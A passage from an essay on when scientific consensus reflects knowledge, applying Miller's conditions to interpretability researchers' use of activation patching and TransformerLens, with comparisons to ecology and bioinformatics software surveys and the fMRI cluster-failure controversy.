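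Miller names three other possible explanations for an agreement, including luck and misfortune. Someone who reads the right time off a broken watch is right by luck. Misfortune is when a shared prejudice or misleading evidence keeps leading people to the wrong conclusion and they have little chance of noticing. Informational cascades can produce both, because some lead researchers to the worse library, and researchers led to the better one are right partly by luck.

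People may also agree for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation although they disagreed about safe doses. According to John Beatty, whom Miller cites, they feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Lock-in is another such reason, since it would keep people on a common library whether or not its methods were correct.

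### Miller's three conditions

Knowledge is the best explanation, according to Miller, when three conditions hold together:

- **Social calibration:** everyone who agrees uses the same standards of evidence, the same formalism and the same basic description of what they are studying.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** the agreement rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way.
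- **Social diversity:** the people who agree come from different social backgrounds and have different interests.

The more fully these conditions hold, the more likely the agreement reflects knowledge.

Social calibration requires agreement on more than words. Delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo approved a joint document. Halfon, whom Miller cites, argues that they had standardized the population data but left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings, so countries could act as if they agreed.

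Steve Fuller objects that even shared equations and standards aren't enough for agreement, because scientists may understand the same theory in different ways and discover this only later. Miller replies that physicists disagree about what the world is like if quantum mechanics is true, but they all use the same mathematics, which fixes what anyone may derive from the theory. Their consensus is real but covers only what the mathematics implies for experiments. Similarly, if two interpretability researchers agreed on how a patch changes a model's output but disagreed about whether the patched component "stores" a fact, their agreement would cover only the change in output.

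Arguments from consilience start from the premise that people who merely copy others add no evidence. Alvin Goldman concludes that another person's agreement counts only if that person reached it partly independently. Miller finds this too strict, because scientists do better when they divide up the work and rely on each other's results. Aviezer Tucker infers that a large group knows something if its members agree without coercion and share no bias or interest that could explain the agreement.

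Miller objects that different biases can lead people to the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and they rejected the theory that bacteria did. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology also suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

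Tucker thinks that many separate biases are very unlikely to line up in this way. Miller replies that this is true only of unanimity, which is rare anyway. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 accept it 99% of the time. Agreement among 90 of the 100 is enough for a consensus.

Miller therefore looks at the evidence itself. A pattern that shows up under several types of microscope probably belongs to the sample and not to one instrument. He asks only for *apparent* consilience, meaning that the group isn't ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict its view. Scientists can weigh mixed evidence in several ways that can give different answers, so nobody can settle beyond dispute whether all of it really agrees.

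To argue that agreement also requires social diversity, Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, imagines that several types of study all find that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer, and that tobacco companies turn out to have funded every one. The discovery doesn't change the data, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Someone could reply that the evidence was never really varied, so requiring varied evidence would have been enough. Miller answers that people would still have to look at who had done the research to discover this.

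Jacob Stegenga argues that stricter methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose as diversity, and that too much diversity makes assessments less disciplined. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, replies that diversity is needed to limit how freely people interpret the evidence. He also argues that groups of similar people may not notice what they don't know. How much diversity is needed probably depends on how much judgment a question takes. Comparing a library's activations with the original model's takes very little judgment, so a varied group would add little, but deciding what a patching result means takes a great deal.

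In his 2013 account, Miller judges an agreement by who agrees and on what evidence. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes also asks how the agreement came about, including whether dissenters had a fair chance to make their case. In his 2024 book, Miller treats the two approaches as complementary.

Finnur Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, argues that outsiders, the people Miller's account is supposed to help, can hardly judge whether lines of evidence are varied or whether experts share standards. Dellsén suggests that they look at the pattern of opinion instead. A consensus with a few dissenters is usually more credible than unanimity, which suggests groupthink. Disagreement on neighboring questions also makes a consensus more credible, because it suggests that the experts are using different evidence.

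By this reasoning, the open disputes about what patching shows slightly strengthen the case for anything interpretability researchers do agree on. But that holds only for questions they have considered, not for defaults that go undisputed because few researchers have noticed them.

### Belief, acceptance and convention

Almost all drivers in Britain keep left because the others do, and they would keep right if the others did. They don't think left is the correct side. Their agreement is a convention, and its success is not evidence that driving on the right is a mistake.

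Scientists often take an attitude somewhere between convention and belief, which philosophers call acceptance. To accept a claim is to choose to treat it as true for some purpose. Some eighteenth-century scientists believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, while others thought of caloric only as a useful device, but all of them reasoned with it. A researcher could take any of the three attitudes to activation patching:

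| Attitude | What the researcher thinks | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Patching finds the components that cause a behavior | Evidence that it doesn't |
| Acceptance | For this study, I will treat the components it finds as causes | Such evidence, or a more useful assumption |
| Convention | I use patching because colleagues and reviewers expect it | Colleagues and reviewers expecting something else |

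Miller counts scientific consensus as a form of acceptance, and he allows that scientists may accept a theory because it is easier to work with. His three conditions are therefore especially important for research tools, because the convenience explanation is also based on ease of use.

Using a library doesn't commit a researcher to any of these attitudes. Suppose two researchers load GPT-2 small in TransformerLens and run the same patching experiment. One reports that the heads with the largest effects produce the model's answer. The other removes those heads, finds that the model answers just as well, and reports that patching was misleading. Both add to the download count, even though the second disputes the method that the first relies on. A third researcher might load the library only to test whether its activations are correct.

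Evidence of agreement therefore has to come from what researchers say, check and defend. The statement "We used TransformerLens" is very weak evidence of a researcher's opinion of the library. A report that the library's outputs matched the original model's on the study's own prompts is much better evidence, as is a reasoned reply to a critic of the method.

Another approach is to ask people why they chose a method. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. They could give several reasons:

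| Answer | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Chose the method for ease of implementation or documentation | 18 |
| Chose it for its popularity | 16 |
| Chose it for its rigorous research backing | 10 |
| Did not check whether the explanation was faithful to the model, or assumed it was | 8 |

This is direct evidence that convenience and popularity influence the choice of methods. It doesn't show whether people value popularity because using a popular method makes their work compatible with other people's or because they take popularity as a sign of quality. The sample is small, and 24 of the 34 participants had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Users of activation patching might answer differently.

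### Whether interpretability researchers share standards

Researchers share an obvious standard for faithful access, which is the original model's own numbers, but standards for judging explanations are much less settled. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but couldn't be compared because the experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues say that researchers still don't widely agree on what good standards are.

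One source of trouble is the choice of metric. Lan and colleagues note that measuring a patch's effect in logits rather than probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. In an invented example, a model gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits and a 10% probability each before patching, with the other 80% spread over the rest of its vocabulary. Patching head A raises the logit of "Mary" by 1, and patching head B lowers the logit of "John" by 2. Head B has the larger effect on the logit difference between the two names, but head A has the larger effect on the probability of "Mary", raising it to about 23%, compared with 11% for head B.

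| | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 0 | 10% |
| Head A patched | 1 | 23% |
| Head B patched | 2 | 11% |

Head B matters twice as much as head A by the first measure, but head A matters far more by the second. The results differ because most of the probability that "John" loses goes to other words. Neither measure is wrong, but two researchers who say "the most important head" can mean different heads, which is the sort of mismatch social calibration is meant to exclude.

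Even the word "interpretability" has no single meaning. The literature sometimes, but not always, treats it as a synonym for "explainability". In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), participants in 10 of 15 interviews agreed that it means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explaining AI models from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22.

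Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a common evaluation with five parts:

- whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behavior the explanation covers
- whether the result survives changes such as a new random seed or a rewording of the prompt
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior
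- whether people can understand and use the explanation.

They define necessity as the share of a model's performance that disappears when a researcher replaces a component's activations with reference values. Applied to the name-mover heads described earlier, whose removal changed the model's preference for the right name from 3.484 to 3.520, the formula gives

1 − 3.520/3.484 ≈ −0.01.

The heads that patching ranked highest thus have a necessity score of about −1%. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report results for all five parts, so a paper following their protocol would have to include this score alongside the patching result. They call the framework a starting point and admit that any threshold for success may be arbitrary. Shared tests exist for parts of the problem, including MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a behavior.

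In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for interpretability claims that tests could prove wrong, that can be reproduced under new conditions, and that predict a model's future failures.

These calls for better standards are less independent than they look, because Fazl Barez is an author of all three papers. But Moshkovitz and colleagues, who don't include Barez, make a similar complaint about explainable AI more widely. They base it on a survey and a count of papers, so the complaint has some of the variety that Miller asks for.

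### Whether the evidence comes from independent methods

Lee and colleagues give an example of why repeating one type of test may not be enough. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine form. A researcher finds a neuron that produces this choice, but in all the researcher's examples, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which wouldn't necessarily. More examples of the same kind can't settle the question, but a sentence about a male teacher could.

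Researchers already have several independent ways to check a patching result. They can remove the component, try prompts of a different kind, or run the same method on a network with random weights, where it should find nothing. Lan and colleagues recommend all three checks but say no system ensures that researchers run them. The name-mover case shows why these checks matter.

Another approach is to check the code behind a claim. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that assesses interpretability research from its code and data as well as its written report. Its developers used it on 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. This can catch a report that doesn't match its experiment. But if the experiment used patching where patching misleads, rerunning the code will give the same misleading result.

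Miller's second condition therefore holds unevenly. Researchers can easily check faithful access independently. The evidence for conclusions about mechanisms is sometimes varied and sometimes comes from a single method, so readers can infer little about agreement on one finding from agreement on another.

### How varied the users are

Researchers in the field work at fairly diverse institutions. Barez and colleagues are 27 authors from universities, companies and nonprofit organizations in several countries. They describe how separate groups studying language and vision gradually came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Lan and colleagues add that the field needs fewer resources than many others and that newcomers can talk to experts on open forums.

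Training is probably less varied. People in different cities and jobs may all have learned patching from ARENA, with the same library and exercises. Miller values diversity partly because people from different backgrounds usually go to different colleges and learn different methods. A shared online course weakens the link between background and method. If its exercises leave out a necessary check, graduates at a university and at a company may leave it out for the same reason.

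None of these papers reports how many TransformerLens users took the course, so the size of this effect is unknown. The most useful agreement would come from people who learned the methods elsewhere, such as statisticians or neuroscientists, and from researchers who would gain from finding a fault, such as developers of rival libraries. Those developers, however, also have an incentive to find faults where there are none.

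### The case for a good track record

One can reasonably argue that all this is too much to ask. Astronomers trusted telescopes before they had a complete theory of optics, and engineers used deep learning successfully before anyone could explain why it worked. If many groups use patching and keep reproducing each other's findings, that record is evidence for the method even if they have never agreed on a definition of a good explanation. Barez and colleagues have released notebooks that reproduce key findings from many of the methods they survey, so readers can check some of this record themselves.

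Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison with deep learning. Deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because models made better predictions on shared tests, but research on explanations has no comparable measure. Users' satisfaction is not a good substitute either. Of the 34 people the researchers surveyed, 26 said explanations had helped them at least moderately, but 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

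They somewhat overstate the difference, since some explanations do lead to measurable results. Lee and colleagues cite a model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays using concepts chosen by medical experts, and its performance improved significantly when experts corrected those concepts. A researcher who predicts that a patch will change a model's output from "Rome" to "Paris" can also check whether it does, though broader claims about mechanisms are harder to test.

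How much replications prove depends on the methods they use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding is equally likely to be real or an artifact of patching, and that another patching experiment would reproduce it 90% of the time in either case. Ten successful repeats would make a coding slip or a fluke less likely, but they wouldn't change the odds that the finding is real rather than an artifact. Now suppose a different method would reproduce the finding 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is an artifact. One success with that method would raise the chance that the finding is real from 50% to 90%.

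Miller's account allows for this kind of evidence. When an agreement fails his conditions, he concludes only that it gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the claim. The claim may still be true, and the people who accept it may have good reasons. A researcher who has read good replications of patching on several tasks can trust it for similar tasks, and would have the same grounds if only ten people used it.

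## Whether popular scientific software is more accurate

If researchers choose software for its accuracy, the popular tools in a field should be more accurate on average. Biology and brain imaging are good fields in which to check this, because several programs compete to do the same job and some jobs have test data with known answers.

### Why scientists say they chose a tool

As a doctoral student in ecology, Lucas Joppa used a program that someone had written years earlier in an unfamiliar language. Joppa had read the paper describing the algorithm but never tried to reproduce it. He trusted the program because he knew its author, a reputable journal had published results obtained with it, and many others had used it.

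Joppa later moved to Microsoft Research and, with colleagues, asked more than 400 people who model where species live why they used their software. *Science* published the results in 2013:

| Reason for choosing the software | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers had validated it against other methods | nearly 30% |
| A close colleague recommended it | 18% |
| Personal recommendation | 9% |
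| The respondent had validated it against other methods | 8% |
| The developer is well respected | 7% |

Among people who used click-and-run programs, 57% cited validation in peer-reviewed papers. Joppa considers this trust misplaced because journals rarely review code. But a published comparison can test a program's output even if nobody reads its code, so these users may have had some evidence from other people's tests. The 8% figure may also understate how many people had tested their software, since it counts only those who gave testing as a primary reason for choosing it.

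*Scientists and software* (Ahmed, McInerny and colleagues, 2015) reports the full survey, which 364 people completed. The most common reasons for choosing a program were that it was free, versatile, the easiest way to do the analysis, the most recognized tool in the discipline, and the only one the respondent knew how to use. The last reason can lock users in, because switching would require learning another program. All five reasons ranked above published validation.

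Few respondents had abandoned a program they once used. Yet of 361 people, 241 said the field's methods needed improvement, and only 48 agreed that researchers took adequate account of uncertainty. This looks a bit like lock-in, though people would also keep using the same program if every alternative had the same faults.

A program may influence how its users judge results. Among users of click-and-run programs, 42% named AUC as the best measure of a model's performance, compared with 27% of those who wrote code. AUC measures how well a model separates places where a species occurs from other places. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from MaxEnt, the most popular click-and-run program, which mainly reports AUC. If so, the software produced some of the users' agreement about how to evaluate models.

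Etherington (2017), in *Species distribution modellers who don't code, want to code!*, read the same data more favorably. Most respondents preferred tools that require code, and many said that transparency and the ability to follow the analysis were main reasons. Both are sensible reasons to choose scientific software. However, Ahmed and colleagues caution that many packages for the programming language R have defaults that many users apply with little thought.

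The survey is from 2011 and didn't use a random sample. The researchers asked over 130 people to take it and pass it on, and posted links on blogs and in software user groups, which probably attracted people who liked their software. But *Software search is not a science, even among scientists* (Hucka and Graham, 2018) found similar habits across several scientific and engineering fields. People mostly looked for software through general web searches, colleagues and the literature.

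### Benchmarks of 498 tools

People can choose software for poor reasons and still end up with the best tool. Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, checked whether this happens in bioinformatics, which develops software for analyzing biological data. They collected 133 benchmarks from 68 papers, covering 498 tools. They included only papers that mainly compared existing tools, had reasonably neutral authors, and used sensible tests.

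Because the benchmarks measured accuracy in different ways, Gardner and colleagues used each tool's rank. The best tool in a benchmark scored 1, the worst scored 0, and the second of five scored 0.75. They then compared these scores with other facts about the tools, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Feature of the tool | Rank correlation with accuracy |
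|---|---|
| Issues on GitHub (bug reports and requests) | 0.23 |
| Forks (copies of the code that other developers have made) | 0.23 |
| Commits (recorded changes to the code) | 0.22 |
| Contributors to the code | 0.21 |
| Version number | 0.15 |
| Citations, age, speed, author's reputation, journal's prestige | No reliable relation |

With almost 500 tools, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.09, so any real link between citations and accuracy is probably small. Because some research areas are larger than others, Gardner and colleagues also compared each tool's citations only with those of its rivals in the same benchmarks. These relative citations didn't predict accuracy either.

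Gardner and colleagues overstate the relationship between development and accuracy when they call it "strong". If the rankings follow the usual bell-curve pattern, a correlation of 0.22 means that, of two tools, the one with more commits is more accurate about 57% of the time, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. That is weaker evidence than the single quick test in the earlier example of an informational cascade, which was right 70% of the time and gave odds of 2.33 to 1.

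It's also unclear whether development causes accuracy. The benchmarks appeared between 2005 and 2020, but the counts of commits and citations date from 2020. Improvements to a tool in 2018 can't explain how it performed in 2012. Perhaps accurate tools attract developers, or good teams both write accurate software and keep working on it.

A tool's numbers of issues and forks correlate slightly with its accuracy, which complicates the claim that popularity is unrelated to accuracy. Both numbers tend to grow as more people work closely with a tool, so they partly measure popularity. We would expect this small correlation if tools improve through use.

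Citations are a poor measure of use. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the first tool for a task appears in a prestigious journal because it is new. Developers of later tools have to compare their work with it and cite it to publish, so the old tool collects citations even from papers showing that a newer one is better. Its citation count mostly reflects its age, so the lack of a link between citations and accuracy doesn't prove that people use inaccurate tools.

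### What good judgment could look like in these data

Users may have abandoned the least accurate tools before the benchmarks began, in which case a benchmark of the surviving tools would miss how well users judged accuracy. Suppose six tools get 50%, 60%, 70%, 95%, 96% and 97% of answers right. Nobody uses the three worst any more, and the other three have 300, 500 and 200 users, respectively. Across all six tools, the rank correlation between accuracy and popularity is 0.76. Across only the three surviving tools, it is −0.5, even though users have rejected every bad tool and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

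Gardner and colleagues tried to include benchmarks that covered every available tool for a task, which should include some of the failures. But their ranks don't show how much the tools differ in accuracy. The last of five tools scores 0 whether it is slightly less accurate than the best one or useless. The result is therefore evidence against researchers picking the single most accurate tool, but they may still avoid very bad ones.

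Users also need software that runs. In *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability*, Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues (2019) gave students up to two hours to try to install each of 98 tools for omics, the large-scale study of genes and other molecules. The students installed 51% within 15 minutes, needed longer for another 21%, and could not install the remaining 28%. Papers describing the tools they could install had significantly more citations (p = 0.032).

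Mangul and colleagues conclude that researchers are more likely to adopt tools that are easier to install. This is plausible, but the tools had collected their citations before the students tried them. Popularity may also make a tool easier to install, since more people are willing to package it and keep it working. The tools in well-maintained package managers, which install software automatically, all worked, while 32% of the others failed. About half of the sampled tools find one kind of genetic variation, so the percentages may not hold for omics in general.

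Researchers can reasonably choose a tool that is 95% accurate and installs in ten minutes over one that is 97% accurate and won't install. Choosing well-maintained software may also improve accuracy slightly, if the bioinformatics results carry over to other fields. DepScope's health score, which rates TransformerLens above NNsight, counts both maintenance and popularity. Gardner's data give some support for treating maintenance as a sign of accuracy, but much less for treating popularity as one.

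### A fault in three popular brain-imaging packages

Benchmarks rank tools against each other, so they can miss a fault that all the tools share. Functional MRI (fMRI) had such a fault. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers then look for voxels that respond to a task. Testing so many voxels produces false alarms, so most researchers look for clusters:

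1. The software keeps every voxel whose response passes a threshold, usually p = 0.01 or the stricter p = 0.001.
2. It checks whether neighboring voxels that passed form a cluster too large to be a coincidence.

*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested how often the brain-imaging packages SPM, FSL and AFNI report activity where there is none. It used real scans of people at rest, treated them as if the people had been doing tasks at made-up times, and ran 3 million random group analyses. Any cluster of activity was therefore a false alarm, and a working method should report one or more in only 5% of analyses. The standard tests of single voxels kept false alarms below 5%, but the standard tests of clusters exceeded that limit.

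*Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (Brown and Behrmann, 2017) introduced an exchange that included a reply to *Cluster failure* from Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI. They objected that the paper had emphasized its highest error rate, 70%, when most were between 20% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one. Eklund and colleagues agreed that this emphasis had made the problem look worse than it was.

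Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out that even if 70% of studies report a false positive, the share of all reported findings that are false can be lower. If 100 studies each find four real clusters and 70 of them also report one false cluster, only 70 of the 470 reported clusters, or 15%, are false.

The main cause was the standard methods' assumption that the similarity between voxels' signals fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software calculated. The methods also assumed that the signal is equally smooth throughout the brain, but its smoothness varies from place to place.

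Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI. Several news outlets focused on the bug, but it had little effect. In one example, fixing it lowered the error rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at the looser threshold and from 11.5% to 8.6% at the stricter one. Fixing every bug of this kind could still leave a field with software that relies on a false assumption.

### How much of the literature was affected

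The paper originally said that its results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. Its authors asked the journal to change this to "a number of fMRI studies", according to the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). The journal first refused because the change concerned interpretation, not fact, but later published the correction. A follow-up, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI studies had used the looser threshold with the standard methods.

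In the same exchange of letters, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada reanalyzed real task data with a method that doesn't rely on the faulty assumption. Nearly all the clusters the standard method had found at the stricter threshold held up. At the looser threshold, only clusters with very strong evidence (a corrected p-value below 0.00001) held up consistently.

Some critics also thought the test's made-up tasks were unrealistic, or objected that everyone in a group had the same one. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analysis with two tasks and, in one version, different timing for each person, but the error rates didn't improve. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. *Cluster failure* had used the default resolution.

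Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster tests fail only at loose thresholds and that this was already well known. Their reply defends the theory behind the software but makes the users' behavior look worse. If experts knew about the problem, thousands of researchers either had not heard of it or used loose thresholds anyway.

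Of 388 fMRI studies from 2017, 52% used SPM, 20% FSL and 18% AFNI. As with repeated patching experiments, agreement between these packages would have been weak evidence that a cluster was real, because all three shared the assumption that caused the errors. The test on resting people revealed the errors because the correct answer was known.

### What users did afterwards

Those 388 studies come from Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, which covered papers published in roughly the year after *Cluster failure*. Of the 270 that tested clusters, 53% used a threshold looser than p = 0.001 or didn't report one. In an earlier survey of papers from 2010 and 2011, the figure was about 61%. The choice varied greatly between packages:

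| Package | Cluster studies using p = 0.001 or stricter |
|---|---|
| SPM | 70.9% |
| AFNI | 37.6% |
| FSL | 23.1% |

FSL's default was p = 0.01, and most of its users kept it. The share who used a strict threshold had hardly changed from about 20% in the earlier survey. The three groups of users could read the same journals and warnings, so it's hard to believe that they weighed the evidence separately and reached such different conclusions. The default is a simpler explanation for FSL's low figure.

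Yeung's survey may have come too early to measure the full effect of *Cluster failure*, because researchers had probably finished many of the surveyed analyses before that paper appeared. But the survey of papers from 2010 and 2011 had already recommended p = 0.001, so the advice wasn't new.

Developers responded faster. By 2017 AFNI offered a test that avoids the faulty assumption, as SPM and FSL already did through add-ons or separate functions. AFNI's maintainers also added a more realistic model of how the similarity between voxels fades with distance. Few of the studies Yeung surveyed used the alternative tests. Only six of the 270 cluster studies used permutation, which repeatedly shuffles the data or flips its signs to estimate how large clusters get by chance.

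Users of another brain-imaging program, GingerALE, did change their practice. The program combines the results of many published studies to find brain regions that respond consistently. According to *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database*, GingerALE's developers fixed errors that had inflated false positives and, in the same 2016 release, made a cluster-based correction the default. That correction became the most popular method from that year on. A prominent paper had recommended it at about the same time, so the new default may not be the only cause. But FSL's users mostly kept an old default despite the warnings, which suggests that changing a default can affect practice more than publishing advice against it.

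Even when researchers cite a source for a setting, they may not have checked that it applies. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (2024) examined 225 papers that cited a well-known article on statistical thresholds. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their threshold. Only 30 of the 152 used the recommended values, and none of those 30 matched both the voxel size and the smoothing that the recommendation assumed. Another 78 used other cluster thresholds, mostly without explaining why. A citation count would still include all these papers as support for the 2009 article.

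## Two occasions on which interpretability researchers had to choose again

Most FSL users kept an old setting after other researchers had warned them about it. Interpretability researchers have twice had a similar reason to reconsider a choice. In April 2026 TransformerLens stopped rewriting models' parameters by default, so people who relied on the rewritten values had to request them explicitly or change their analysis. A year earlier, several teams found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the field's most popular methods, did worse than much simpler techniques. Nobody had to switch libraries in either case, so both are better evidence about defaults and methods than about the choice of a library.

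### What weight processing did

The library's technical notes, *further comments*, explain the four main steps of the old processing. The first concerns LayerNorm, an operation that GPT-2 and similar models apply whenever a component reads an activation. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activation's numbers and divides by their typical size. Call the result x̂. LayerNorm then multiplies each number by a learned scale, γ, and adds a learned shift, β. The component multiplies what it receives by its own weights, W, and adds a constant, b. Everything after x̂ is simple multiplication and addition, so the library can "fold" it into one step:

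W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag γ)x̂ + (Wβ + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and diag γ is a matrix with the scales along its diagonal. For example, if all the quantities are single numbers, with W = 3, γ = 2, β = 1 and b = 4, both sides equal 6x̂ + 7. The model still computes the same thing, but a researcher who looks up the component's weight finds 6 instead of 3.

In the second step, the library centers each component's output by subtracting its average. Components add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read it only through LayerNorm, which subtracts the average anyway, so the model's predictions stay the same. If the residual stream would have held (5, 3, 1), it now holds (2, 0, −2). The length of this vector falls from 5.9 to 2.8, which affects anyone who studies the size of activations.

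The third step centers the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. A model converts logits into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. In a two-word vocabulary, for example, a component might add 4 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to that of "John". Centering subtracts the average, 3, and leaves 1 and −1. The difference is still 2, so if nothing else contributed, the model would give "Mary" a probability of 88% either way. But the original scores suggest that the component raises the scores of both names, while the centered scores suggest that it promotes "Mary" and suppresses "John". This ambiguity affects papers that report the score for "John" alone instead of the difference.

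The last step moves a constant out of the attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of values from different tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If the values are 5 and 1 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 3.8. If the head also adds a constant 2 to every value, the average is 5.8, and the extra 2 is the same whatever the head attends to. The library therefore counts the 2 as part of the whole layer's output rather than the head's. This makes sense, but it can change a ranking of heads by the size of their output.

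### Which models allow centering

Centering what components write is valid only if the next operation subtracts the average anyway. Llama and many other newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the typical size but subtracts nothing. For the activation above, the two operations give:

| | From (5, 3, 1) | From the centered (2, 0, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
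| RMSNorm | (1.46, 0.88, 0.29) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |

With RMSNorm, centering changes what the next component receives, so a library must skip it. Folding the scale γ still works. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* therefore tells users to turn off centering and the folding of shifts when they fold RMSNorm.

Centering the unembedding works with any type of normalization, but only if the logits go straight into softmax. Gemma 2 first squeezes its logits into a fixed range. Adding the same number to all of them before this step changes the differences between them afterwards, which changes the prediction.

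Even a valid weight-processing step can introduce rounding errors. In models like Mixtral, a tiny error can send a token to a different sub-network, so TransformerLens advises users to skip weight processing or run the model at higher precision.

### Why the maintainers reversed the default

Larson explains that any difference between TransformerLens's own version of a model and Hugging Face's could cause bugs. The new loader, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's code. For each type of model, a small adapter records where the parts are and gives them uniform names. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 started with 48 architectures.

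Larson's announcement doesn't argue that weight processing was a mistake, and it cites no published criticism of it. The new default follows from the aim of giving users the same model that Hugging Face provides. Anyone who wants the old values can call a compatibility mode after loading, which applies all four steps. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists when to use it:

| Analysis | Old processing needed? |
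|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution (how much each component adds to a word's score) | Yes |
| Logit lens (which word an intermediate activation would predict) | Yes |
| Size of the residual stream | Yes |
| Comparing logits with Hugging Face's | No |
| Generating text to compare with Hugging Face's | No |

According to the same page, direct logit attribution gives wrong results on unprocessed weights. This is true if it uses the usual shortcut of multiplying a component's output by the unembedding and leaving out γ. Suppose component A adds 3 to the first number of the normalized activation, component B adds 4 to the second, and the unembedding gives both numbers a weight of 1 for "Mary". If γ is 2 for the first number and 0.5 for the second, A contributes 6 and B contributes 2. The shortcut gives 3 and 4, which wrongly ranks B above A. Folding γ into the unembedding changes the weights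 to 2 and 0.5, so the same shortcut then gives the correct 6 and 2.

A researcher can also leave the weights unchanged and multiply by γ explicitly. Tuned Lens, an earlier tool for reading predictions from intermediate layers, applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial turns off TransformerLens's folding to avoid applying it twice. Neither default suits every analysis. A recipe written for one can give wrong results under the other, and the error is easy to miss because the code still runs and returns a plausible ranking.

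The compatibility mode overwrites the model's weights, so the only way to undo it is to load the model again. Its documentation includes a warning against calling it twice.

### How users responded to version 3.0

Upgrading did not force anyone to choose, because the old loading call still works throughout version 3 and still processes the weights. TransformerLens's migration guide sets no hard deadline to stop using it. The values a user gets therefore depend on which call they copied.

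The migration guide shows the old activation names working on a model loaded the new way, but the compatibility page lists them as available only after the compatibility call. If the guide is right, someone who updates only the loading line of an old notebook gets unprocessed values under the old names, and may not notice because there is no error message.

The developers made supporting existing code a priority. In an update on Manifund, Bryce Meyer reported that the beta version covered 90% of use cases but would stay in beta until it covered all of them. One would expect this if rewriting notebooks was a lot of work for users, but careful developers avoid breaking working code anyway.

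After the release, a contributor wrote a new tool for direct logit attribution and tested it on a small model in compatibility mode, which applies the old processing that the analysis needs. The tests on TransformerLens's GitHub page check that the components' scores add up to the model's real logit difference, apart from a fixed bias term. This is a good sign of deliberate use, but it is a single case, and one of the maintainers had reviewed the code. Larson also planned a user survey, which could reach people who never contribute code.

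Staying with the old loader is getting riskier. Its acceptance tests, which check that it works as a whole, are switched off because of a technical problem. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that changes to the loader's internals are therefore "essentially untested" at that level. The maintainers intend to remove the old loader in the next major version. Users who switch then will do so because it is gone, whatever they think of weight processing.

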